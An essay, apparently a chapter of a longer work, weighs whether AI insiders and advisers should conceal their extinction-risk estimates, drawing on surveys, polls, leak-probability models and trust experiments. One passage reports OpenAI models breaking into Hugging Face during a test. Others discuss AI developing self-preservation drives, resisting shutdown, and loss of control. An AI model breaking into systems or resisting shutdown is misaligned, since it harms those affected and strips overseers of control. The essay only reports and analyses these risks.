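A secret that nobody could defend openly might still do good if the people keeping it know better than everyone else and the truth would do harm. Plato assumes both when he compares his rulers to doctors, and Sidgwick leaves the person with the secret to judge both. The adviser assumes she understands AI better than the minister does and that he would take the truth badly, and Ruth assumes the same about the public.

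### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published in one of six leading journals and conferences in 2023. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

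The survey asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In the 2023 survey the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A median can double without many people changing their minds, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The spread of answers matters more. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

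The adviser's 20% is therefore above the median but far from extreme. She was afraid of seeming a crank, but she could show the minister that about a quarter of the researchers who answered gave a higher figure. She would have to add that the question also covered a permanent loss of power, so the answers aren't all estimates of the chance that everyone will die.

The figures are uncertain, though. Nine in ten people didn't reply, and those who did may worry about AI more or less than the rest. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method. But even a perfect sample wouldn't make the respondents good at forecasting. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. AI Impacts isn't sure why the answers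 are 56 years apart. If the wording of a question about work can make that much difference, these researchers probably don't have a precise figure for extinction either.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 answered. Two-thirds were academics, and only about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme. He found two clusters of beliefs. One group sees AI as a tool that we can always switch off and wants powerful AI fairly soon. The other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and wants more caution. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 for "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and academics averaged 2.9.

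The people who saw AI as a tool also knew less about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so this doesn't show that the sceptics would worry if they read more. The safety researchers also knew slightly less than the others about machine learning. So an insider who hides her estimate because outsiders "don't understand the arguments" should expect some of those outsiders to think the same about her.

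The two groups also overlap, despite their labels. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. An official would learn more from this result than from a spokesman for either group.

### What people inside the companies can see

Insiders do have one advantage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data on later models months in advance. Insiders may therefore be warning about progress that nobody else can observe. AI Impacts' survey probably misses much of this knowledge, because people at the leading companies publish less than they used to and so were less likely to be invited.

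It is less clear whether insiders' advantage extends to predicting a catastrophe. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may have seen something that the academics hadn't, or people who expect explosive growth may go to work for the companies that are trying to bring it about.

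Current and former AI company researchers disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of their estimates. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, without giving a date. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and called even that level of risk absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

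Irving and Nanda gave their figures in interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed with current and former laboratory staff. Palisade admits that it approached its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. This kind of selection can make a large difference. When people at a public event about AI risk at Harvard were asked nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked, before anybody had spoken, their median answer was between 40% and 60%. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers that they were right to be suspicious of her, since a laboratory pays her.

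Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a percentage makes a guess sound scientific, as though the expert had data that the rest of us lack. She is right that no such data exist. An AI researcher who says 10% is reporting how worried he is, not a rate counted from past cases. His worry is still worth knowing, just as a structural engineer's unease about a bridge is worth knowing before he has done any calculations.

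So insiders know more than ministers about what AI can do now and may be able to do next year. But their knowledge hasn't brought them anywhere near agreement on whether AI will kill everyone, and Plato's comparison of the ruler to a doctor holds only if the experts can diagnose the patient.

### Keeping a secret when experts disagree

If the adviser gives every researcher's estimate in the survey equal weight, she should use the mean, because a few estimates of 50% raise the expected danger more than many estimates of 1% lower it. The mean is about 18%, so she can keep her 20% more or less unchanged, while someone who thinks the risk is 1% has to justify a larger departure from the survey.

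But this doesn't help her decide whether to conceal it. Her first calculation was that concealment would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points and candour by 0.3. If the real risk is 1% instead of 20%, and each law cuts it by the same proportion as before, both figures become twenty times smaller and concealment still comes out ahead. The advantage falls from sixteen million expected lives to 800,000, which she would still think a good reason to mislead one man. The result would reverse if the minister were likely enough to listen to the truth, but AI researchers know more about the size of the risk than about how ministers react.

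Disagreement is a bigger problem for Owen, who is acting on his view in secret. Suppose ten people at his company each consider secretly collecting evidence against the next release, and that doing so would cause more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of getting this wrong. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any one member of a group can act alone, the person who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. Owen can guard against this by asking a few people who know the facts and disagree with him, but he would have to tell them his plan.

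The same reasoning would favour Ruth's silence if she knew how to make a dangerous virus, because one talkative researcher can reveal what nine discreet ones wanted to hide. But other researchers have been publishing their estimates for years, so Ruth's 20% would only add one more opinion to a public argument. It would be a useful one, since surveys tend to miss people at the leading companies.

A non-expert can act sensibly on a wide range of estimates. The minister could pass the testing law whether the chance was 2% or 17%, and he could decide which experts he found more convincing. Ministers are in the same position when they have to set interest rates or close schools in an epidemic. A commenter on Hanania's post argued that both figures call for much the same policy, which is to work very hard to reduce the chance. This goes too far, since a government might stop a technology at 17%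 that it would only regulate at 2%.

### What the public already believed

The surveys don't suggest that the public needs protecting from the idea of extinction. In October 2025, almost a year before the best-known insiders' warnings, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that people would lose control of AI.

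It's hard to compare these answers with the researchers' percentages, because "somewhat likely" could mean a 60% chance to one person and no definite estimate to another. But Ruth can't say that the public has never thought about the danger and would be shocked to learn of it. The people who expected the worst didn't act as if they had panicked, either. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used a chatbot said it was at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles finds this combination troubling, since people seem to accept that they may be destroyed and then carry on as usual.

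If most people already fear extinction and carry on as normal, Ruth could take some comfort in that, because sharing her estimate might not make much difference. But then her silence wouldn't protect the company from anything, and it would still mislead her friends about what she thinks.

Ruth particularly feared that an outcry would close the company and leave the field to a more reckless rival. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options on the pace of development, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. So Ruth may be right about which way the public would push. However, 86%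 also supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Such rules would apply to every company in the country, which doesn't fit her story of one careful company closing alone.

She could still worry about foreign rivals, but a pollster has asked the public about that too. In a survey for Politico in September 2026, 53% of Canadians and of Britons preferred falling behind other countries to taking risks with safety, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Almost half of Donald Trump's voters said that America shouldn't fall behind even if staying ahead is risky. These people have heard her argument and disagree about it. She may think the Canadians are wrong, but she is no longer keeping a shocking fact from people who can't handle it.

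### Does talk of extinction crowd out everything else?

Some critics have argued that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. If so, an insider might have a public-spirited reason to keep her worst fear to herself. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the critics' claim. The 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

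The experiments are good evidence about worry, but they don't rule out some crowding out in politics, because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a minister can get two bills through parliament in a year. They do remove the simplest reason for thinking that a person who hears about extinction will stop caring about fraud. The adviser's two subjects fit together, since the same testing law addresses both.

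Another objection is that people hear the warning and do nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand rules for AI, but they argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talking about extinction is a bad way to achieve this. They give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they can't. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story about rapidly improving AI sounds far-fetched. And they engage more readily with things they can connect to their own lives, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

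They also tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. In surveys they ran in June 2025, of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the public ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after famous scientists signed warnings, but searches about regulating AI rose in August 2025 after news reports of suicides connected with chatbots.

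The message test is the strongest part of this, and the psychology is shakier. The claim about death comes from terror management theory, but Klein and colleagues (2022) didn't find the effect when they tried to repeat one of the theory's classic experiments in many laboratories, in *Many Labs 4*. Trippenbach and colleagues also mention a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that moved the public although it was about the possible deaths of nearly everyone. They explain that millions of viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That seems right, but it implies that warnings about AI will work better once people have seen AI do something alarming.

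This paper gives campaigners good reason to begin with jobs and children. It doesn't give them a reason to leave extinction out, because the test didn't measure whether people who heard about it trusted the campaigners less or turned against regulation. A theme can come last because it bores people, which is not the harm the adviser feared. She also wasn't trying to mobilise anybody. She was speaking privately to a man who had asked her what to worry about, and whose job is to act on things that most voters rarely think about.

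### Candour about vaccines

The best test of whether candour backfires comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when health authorities had to decide how much to say about the drawbacks of vaccines. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, in samples chosen to represent both countries. Some participants read vague, reassuring information about a vaccine, while others read specific information that was either favourable or unfavourable.

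People who read specific unfavourable information were less willing to be vaccinated, so officials had some reason to fear candour. But they also trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it left them less trusting of the authorities and more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

Whether the result applies to AI depends on what the speaker wants people to accept. Health authorities wanted people to take a vaccine, and its drawbacks were reasons not to. An AI company that is frank about the danger is in a similar position, since some people will want less to do with its products. But the adviser wants the minister to accept a law against the danger. The frightening fact is a reason to accept the law, so the experiment gives her no grounds to expect the drop in acceptance that the health authorities saw.

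The gain in trust is more likely to carry over, but there are reasons for caution. A health authority can support its candour with trial results, while the adviser has only her judgement and that of people who disagree with her. The experiments also recorded what people said just after reading a short text, not how they behaved months later. And many of the people who speak about AI start with less trust. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Candour could help speakers who are this widely distrusted, or it could sound like another trick. The adviser is closer to the health authority, since the minister presumably trusted her enough to ask.

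### Plain speaking in Washington

The people who kept quiet in Washington were afraid of losing officials' respect, and public polls can't show whether they would have lost it by speaking openly. OliviaJ and Eli Tyre both told of people who lost standing by mentioning extinction, but their accounts were second-hand.

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023), a dialogue on LessWrong, Akash Wasil describes the 50 to 70 meetings he had with congressional staff in May and June 2023 about the dangers of AI. Most of the staff were willing to listen. This is stronger evidence than a rumour about one office, but those who agreed to meet him were probably more curious than their colleagues, and congressional staff are used to being polite to visitors. The timing also helped. Many of the best-known scientists in the field had just signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction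 from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so he could raise extinction without it seeming to be his own idea.

Wasil's account and Nate Soares's story about the dinner both come from people who favour speaking plainly, while the two discouraging stories came through people who were torn about doing so. By the standards of social science, this is weak evidence. But an insider who has kept quiet for years because of what happened to somebody else's acquaintance might try one frank meeting and see how it goes.

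### Were the people who spoke out discredited?

In September 2026 a large number of insiders said openly what many had been saying privately. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. If speaking openly about the risk discredits people, these statements should have discredited the insiders who made them.

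Between 13 and 15 September, Politico's pollsters surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. They asked whether laboratory staff really believed that AI might kill us all or were carrying out a marketing stunt. In all six countries, adults leaned towards thinking the staff were sincere. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

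Other experts also spoke up. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that Coxon was right. This is roughly what Tyre hoped for when he suggested that many people speak up together.

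Politicians disagreed about the warnings, but they paid attention. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that if the people developing the technology were being clear, Europe should be too. Donald Trump called the warnings a hoax, and after that the American parties became very unlikely to agree on regulation soon. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, also accused those raising the alarm of exaggerating. Trump's voters were more likely than Kamala Harris's to think the warnings were all marketing. So the adviser's fear had some basis. If her minister thinks as Trump does, he may well dismiss her, and the opinion of 2,000 strangers won't help her get the law through.

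Even among Trump's voters, though, 44% wanted a pause in developing more advanced AI and 40% wanted development to continue, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Among all Americans, the split was 48% to 31%. The public doesn't seem to have written off the people asking for caution. The critics Axios describes were scornful specifically of companies that warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get there faster. That problem comes from what these companies do, so a chief executive wouldn't solve it by keeping his fears to himself.

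The warnings may not have caused much of the public's fear. According to a Bloomberg article, published in Greek as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the people predicting doom had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Then OpenAI revealed in July that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and other developers disclosed similar incidents. When Coxon spoke, people had a recent example to think of. This is what one would expect from Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, and it makes the good reception in September 2026 weak evidence of how officials would have received the same words in 2021 or 2024.

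Support for strict measures also existed before Coxon resigned. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters on a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human thinking and can resist being switched off. The poll found 68% in favour, including 63% of Republicans. It came out the day after Coxon resigned, so the pollsters had probably finished most of their interviews before then. The question described the bill in a sentence or two and didn't require respondents to consider its downsides, which usually makes any proposal more popular. Even so, insiders who spent years asking for mild measures because a halt sounded extreme may have long misjudged the public.

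The experts still disagree. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a survey of 103 AI researchers in the first days of October. Almost 40% thought the development of the most advanced systems should slow down, and nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. A minister who asks two of these researchers what to worry about may get quite different answers, but he can still use them as long as both researchers tell him what they really think.

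## Estimate the chance and cost of discovery

Neither of the adviser's calculations included the chance that the minister would find out what she really thinks. If he does, he may stop trusting her and be slower to trust the next person who warns him. A consequentialist adviser therefore has to estimate how likely discovery is and how much harm it would do.

### The break-even point

Suppose a concealment gains B if it stays hidden. If it is discovered, the gain disappears and a further loss of L follows. If the chance of discovery is q, the expected value is (1 − q)B − qL, which is positive only when q is below B/(B + L). With B = 10 and L = 40, the limit is 10/50, or 20%. Someone who is only 75% sure of keeping that secret shouldn't try, because the expected value is −2.5.

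If the minister ignores a later warning because the adviser deceived him, L consists of lives, not just his hurt feelings. So even if human survival is at stake and B is enormous, L may be enormous too. The limit depends only on the ratio of B to L, so it is still 20% if both are a billion times larger.

Honesty usually gains something too, which the formula leaves out. If honesty gains H, the limit falls to (B − H)/(B + L). In the adviser's first calculation, concealment cut the risk of extinction by 0.5 percentage points and honesty cut it by 0.3. Suppose discovery would cancel the 0.5-point gain and add 2 points of risk through lost trust, the same one-to-four ratio as before. Then she should conceal only if the chance of discovery is below 0.2/2.5, or 8%.

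Sometimes discovery doesn't undo the gain. The hospital keeps Tom's money even if the village learns about his aunt's tomb, so his limit was B/L, or 25% if B = 10 and L = 40. The adviser may be in the same position if the testing law passes before the minister finds out, but a minister who feels tricked may not defend the law against repeal.

### How a secret gets out

Suppose five people know a secret, and each has a 2% chance per year of letting it out, by talking too much or falling out with the others. The chance that all five keep quiet for a year is 0.98^5, or about 90%, so the chance of discovery is about 10%. If fifty people have to keep the secret for three years, the chance that nobody talks is 0.98^150, and the chance of discovery is about 95%.

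If each person-year of concealment carries a 2% chance of discovery, a group that accepts at most a 20% chance overall can keep a secret for about eleven person-years, because 0.98^11 is about 0.8. One person reaches that limit after eleven years, five people after a little over two years, and fifty people in less than three months.

The adviser may think she is the one person in this example. But if she tells other AI safety people "one in five", as insiders often do, any of them can mention it to the minister, perhaps without knowing that she hasn't.

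The risk of discovery also grows with the number of groups keeping secrets. Suppose twenty organisations each hide their worst fears from officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of discovery. The chance that officials discover at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and an official who has caught one will wonder whether the others are hiding something too.

This can make concealment look sensible to every organisation even when it is bad for all of them. With B = 10, L = 40 and a 10% chance of discovery, each organisation expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Now suppose that each of the other nineteen organisations also loses 5 in trust whenever one is discovered, or 95 altogether. The expected value of each concealment to the whole group is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 135 = −4.5, so if all twenty conceal, their combined expected loss is 90.

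These figures assume that each person's chance of leaking is independent of their colleagues'. In practice, colleagues are often alike. Suppose that in nine organisations out of ten nobody ever talks, while in the tenth each person has a 20% chance per year of talking. The average is still 2%, but a group of fifty in a randomly chosen organisation now has only a 10% chance of discovery over three years, instead of 95%, because a leak is almost certain in the tenth organisation and never happens in the other nine. An insider may know her colleagues well enough to judge which kind of organisation she is in, but people who get on well usually think theirs is the discreet kind, as OpenAI's founders probably did in 2016.

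Correlation between organisations makes discovery less likely but exposes more secrets at once. If all twenty store their plans on the same server, and one break-in would reveal everything, the chance that officials discover anything falls from 88% to 10%, but any discovery would expose all twenty. On average two organisations lose their secret either way, so sharing a server replaces a likely embarrassment for a few with a small chance of disaster for the whole field.

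### Three scandals and a formula

The 2% is only an illustration. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the real figure from three secrets that came out:

- Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance after about six years. The agency had 30,000 staff.
- Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Grimes counts 25 years of wrongdoing and 6,700 staff.
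- Frederic Whitehurst exposed unreliable forensic science at the FBI's laboratory. Grimes counts six years and 500 staff.

If each of N people has a chance p of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average rate of failure, φ, and puts the chance of exposure after t years at 1 − e^(−φt). To estimate p, he assumes that each secret he studied had a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. He gets about four in a million per person per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI.

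Using the lowest figure, he estimates that a faked moon landing involving NASA's 411,000 employees would have had a 95% chance of exposure within four years. To keep that chance below 5%, a conspiracy could include at most about 2,500 people for five years, or 125 for a century.

This is reassuring for anyone with a small secret, because even the FBI rate is about eighty times lower than 2%. But Grimes deliberately counted whole staffs instead of the people who knew, to be generous to the conspirators. He mentions that 28 FBI analysts worked on hair evidence, the best-known part of the scandal. If only they had known, the leak rate would have been about 0.4% a year. The choice makes an enormous difference for fifty people who have to keep a secret for three years:

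| Chance that one person leaks in a year | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.06% |
| 0.025% (FBI, 500 people) | 4% |
| 0.4% (FBI, 28 people) | nearly 50% |
| 2% (the illustration) | 95% |

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail*, objects that all three secrets Grimes studied came out. Nobody can list the secrets that people have kept successfully, so nobody knows what proportion fail. Grimes concedes that using exposed cases may make his leak rate too high, but thinks his generous estimates of how many people knew each secret more than make up for it. He may be right, but nobody can measure how much the exposed cases raise the rate.

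A reader wrote in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that the values Grimes had put into the model were "completely unsupportable". Grimes corrected the equations that cover groups whose size changes over time, and said in *Correction* (2016) that his conclusions still held because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

Hagen also denies that one leak is enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said the telephone company was giving the National Security Agency access to huge amounts of data. Congress took an interest, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. Buxtun also tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. So a rumour that the adviser is privately terrified might do her no harm, although the minister can call her in and ask about it without needing documents.

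Hagen adds, following the philosopher David Coady, that many secrets only have to last until they have served their purpose. For example, Ilya Sutskever's email about openness and recruitment came out after eight years, long after the people OpenAI wanted to recruit had joined. If four people knew about the email, Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about 2% per person per year. This is only one case, and we know about it only because it came out, so Hagen's objection applies to it too. But it does show one way a secret known to few people can end, since OpenAI published the email itself after the founders fell out.

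### Lies for your own good

The loss when a secret comes out is even harder to estimate. *Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) reports seven experiments, with 2,260 people in total, on how people react to paternalistic lies, which are meant to help the hearer but require the liar to guess what would be best for him.

*A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018) describes an experiment on how people feel about deception. Participants received a message, supposedly from a stranger, about whether a coin had landed on heads or tails. They then said which they thought it was, and their answer decided which lottery they entered. Afterwards they learned whether the stranger had lied and what each answer was worth. The messages actually came from a computer, so the experiment relied on deceiving its participants.

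In one version, believing the lie got people two lottery tickets instead of one. They rated the liar's moral character 4.5 out of 7 and an honest stranger's 4.0, although the difference may have been due to chance. In the other version, the lie moved people from a lottery with a likelier small prize to one with a less likely big prize, or the reverse, and an earlier test had found that people liked the two lotteries about equally. In this version, the liar scored 3.6 and the honest stranger 4.9.

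The researchers then tested whether people disliked the lie only because it left them with an option they didn't want. They first asked participants whether they would prefer $10 immediately or $30 in three months. Participants who got their preferred option were less satisfied if it came through a lie. But those who got it through a lie were still slightly more satisfied than people who got the other option honestly, so participants cared about the outcome as well as honesty.

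In another experiment, participants could take away up to $10 from the stranger's possible bonus. They took $1.97 on average from liars and $1.23 from honest strangers. Some participants had received a note in which the stranger claimed to be trying to get them what they would want. The note improved their opinion of a liar's character, but they took just as much money from liars as participants without the note did.

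The closest match to the AI case is a story about an official who denies a security threat because he thinks the public can do nothing about it and would only worry. People rated him 3.3 out of 7. When the story made clear that he meant well, his rating rose only to 3.7.

The adviser might say that her lie, if it was one, is more like the extra lottery ticket, since almost everyone prefers survival to extinction. The minister won't dispute that, but he will dispute her guess that he couldn't be trusted with the truth, and he probably considers himself a good listener. She could have reduced the problem by asking him early on whether he wanted to hear about dangers that most people find far-fetched. Lupoli and colleagues had people read about friends, coworkers and doctors who lied. Readers judged liars who had discussed what the other person wanted less harshly than those who had only guessed.

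These experiments don't supply a value for L. The stakes were small, and people reacted within minutes and didn't have to decide whether to work with the liar again. A 74-cent difference in the fine is weak evidence that nobody forgives a paternalistic lie. But the experiments do show that good intentions are a weaker defence than a well-meaning liar is likely to expect.

### The mask advice

People often cite the American advice on face masks in early 2020 as a noble lie that backfired. Mediaite's *Dr. Fauci Admits Feds Initially Misled About Face Masks* reports that on 29 February the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that they were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, but that everyone would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. On 8 March, CBS News' *March 2020* quoted Anthony Fauci, the government's leading expert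 on infectious diseases, as saying "There's no reason to be walking around with a mask." He said masks protected people less than they thought, and that wearers touched their faces more often.

On 3 April, the government began recommending face coverings in public. According to PolitiFact, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it had changed its advice because of studies on how people without symptoms spread the virus. But in June Fauci told TheStreet, a financial news website, that masks had been in very short supply. In a later interview, he said the mixed message had been "well meant to allow masks to be available for health workers".

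Adams or Fauci lied if he believed that masks would help ordinary people and told them otherwise to save supplies. Their later explanations don't show that either did. The shortage explains why they didn't want people buying masks, but not what they thought masks did. Fauci's statement matched the CDC's guidance at the time, and he changed his advice when the CDC did. Adams mentioned the needs of health workers in the same tweet, so he wasn't hiding his motive. The weakest part of his message was the flat claim that masks didn't work for the public. If the shortage made him sound surer than he was, he misled people even if he thought the claim was true.

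A writer at Gizmodo suggested that Fauci could have been honest and said that masks worked but that doctors and nurses needed them first. Some people would have bought them anyway, but the writer pointed out that the government was already seizing most shipments.

We know little about how the episode affected trust. WNYC's *Fauci*, which includes the interview about the mixed message, reports that Fauci thought the conflicting advice had helped sow distrust and was still making the outbreak harder to control. He was in a good position to judge, but he hadn't measured the effect. Masks had also become a partisan issue, and Donald Trump had said he wouldn't wear one, so the effect of the early advice is hard to isolate. The vaccine experiments are better evidence that vague reassurance reduces trust.

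The episode does suggest a harm that the formula leaves out. Once people know that officials had a reason to mislead them, an honest change of mind looks like an admission of earlier lying. When the CDC said it had learned something new about the virus, many people concluded that it had been lying all along. The same could happen to the adviser. If new evidence persuaded her that the risk was 5% instead of 20%, a minister who knew what she had once hidden would wonder whether she was hiding something again.

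### When nobody finds out

Some costs of concealment arise even if nobody discovers it. Early in the pandemic, the journalist Kelsey Piper warned her family more frankly than she warned her readers. She didn't lie to her readers, and nobody caught her. She later disclosed the difference herself on Twitter, writing "I deeply regret not telling my readers sooner what I told my family". Her readers would reasonably have assumed that she was as calm as her articles sounded, and some of them may have lost time to prepare.

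The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a similar regret. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, he recalls that by the second half of February 2020 he had accepted that millions of people might die. But he would never have warned people loudly, because he had always followed sensible mainstream authorities. Many other people were presumably doing the same, and some of those authorities may have been following one another.

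The economist Timur Kuran studied this process in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Preference falsification is his term for misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. Each person who does this makes the majority view look more popular than it is, which puts more pressure on everyone else. People also stop hearing the arguments for the unpopular view, so some of them stop holding it even in private.

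Suppose ten researchers at Ruth's company, including Ruth, privately put the risk at 20%. Ann will say so in public whatever the others do. Ruth will speak once one other person has, a third researcher will speak once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. When Ann speaks, Ruth follows, and soon all ten have spoken. Now suppose Ruth is slightly more timid and waits for two. Ann speaks, nobody follows, and outsiders conclude that Ann is an eccentric. Nine people agree with her, but Ruth's extra caution has kept all nine, including Ruth, silent.

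Real researchers don't have such tidy thresholds. But Kuran's account fits Leahy and Alfour's complaint that people kept telling them most of the field disagreed with them. It also fits the events of September 2026, when several insiders spoke up soon after Jacob Coxon resigned, although the summer's security incidents had given them other reasons to speak.

This can happen with reasons as well as estimates. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he first took up the subject to defend open-source AI, because he worried that a few companies would become too powerful. In public he had mostly argued that open source was good for innovation and for spreading the technology. He believed those arguments too, but readers who shared his main worry couldn't tell that he had it, and anyone with a good answer to it had no reason to offer it to him.

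If silence does harm C whether or not anyone discovers it, the highest chance of discovery at which concealment is worthwhile falls to (B − C)/(B + L). With B = 10 and L = 40, a C of 5 lowers that limit from 20% to 10%. If C is 10 or more, concealment isn't worthwhile even when discovery is impossible. The adviser's C includes the lost benefit of whatever the minister would have done with her estimate, such as asking other advisers for theirs.

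### Who does the sum

The adviser has to estimate B, L and q, and her wish to avoid an awkward conversation can bias her estimates. Ruth also has a salary to protect. Suppose the true values for Ruth's silence are B = 10, L = 40 and q = 30%. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so she should speak. But suppose she overestimates the benefit by half, at 15, and puts the cost and chance of discovery at half their true values, 20 and 15%. She then gets 0.85 × 15 − 0.15 × 20 = 9.75 and wrongly concludes that her silence is justified.

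Ruth might be able to defend each of these errors on its own, but together they raise her limit from 20% to 43% and make discovery seem less likely. They don't cancel out, because each one favours the choice that lets her keep her job and avoid a row.

The harm from discovery is also easier to overlook than the benefits of concealment. Ruth thinks every day about what would happen if her company closed, but the harm from discovery lies in the future, and much of it would fall on people she may never meet, such as a researcher at another company whose warning nobody believes. In the example of the twenty organisations, each director correctly counted the harm to his own organisation but left out the other 95 of the 135 units.

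Even among people without a stake, those who conceal will tend to be those who overestimated B or underestimated L. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and it applies whenever one person's silence is enough to leave somebody misinformed.

Experience doesn't correct the errors either, because an adviser has to tell ministers the truth to find out how they react and revise her forecast. If she never tells them, she can go on believing for twenty years that they would have laughed.

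She could test her calculation with less favourable numbers. If she halves B and doubles L, the limit falls from 10/50 to 5/85, or about 6%, and she can ask whether she is still sure the secret is safe enough. She should also get her estimate of L from somebody with no reason to make it small, such as a retired minister. She could describe the case to him without naming anyone and ask what he would have done on the day he found out.
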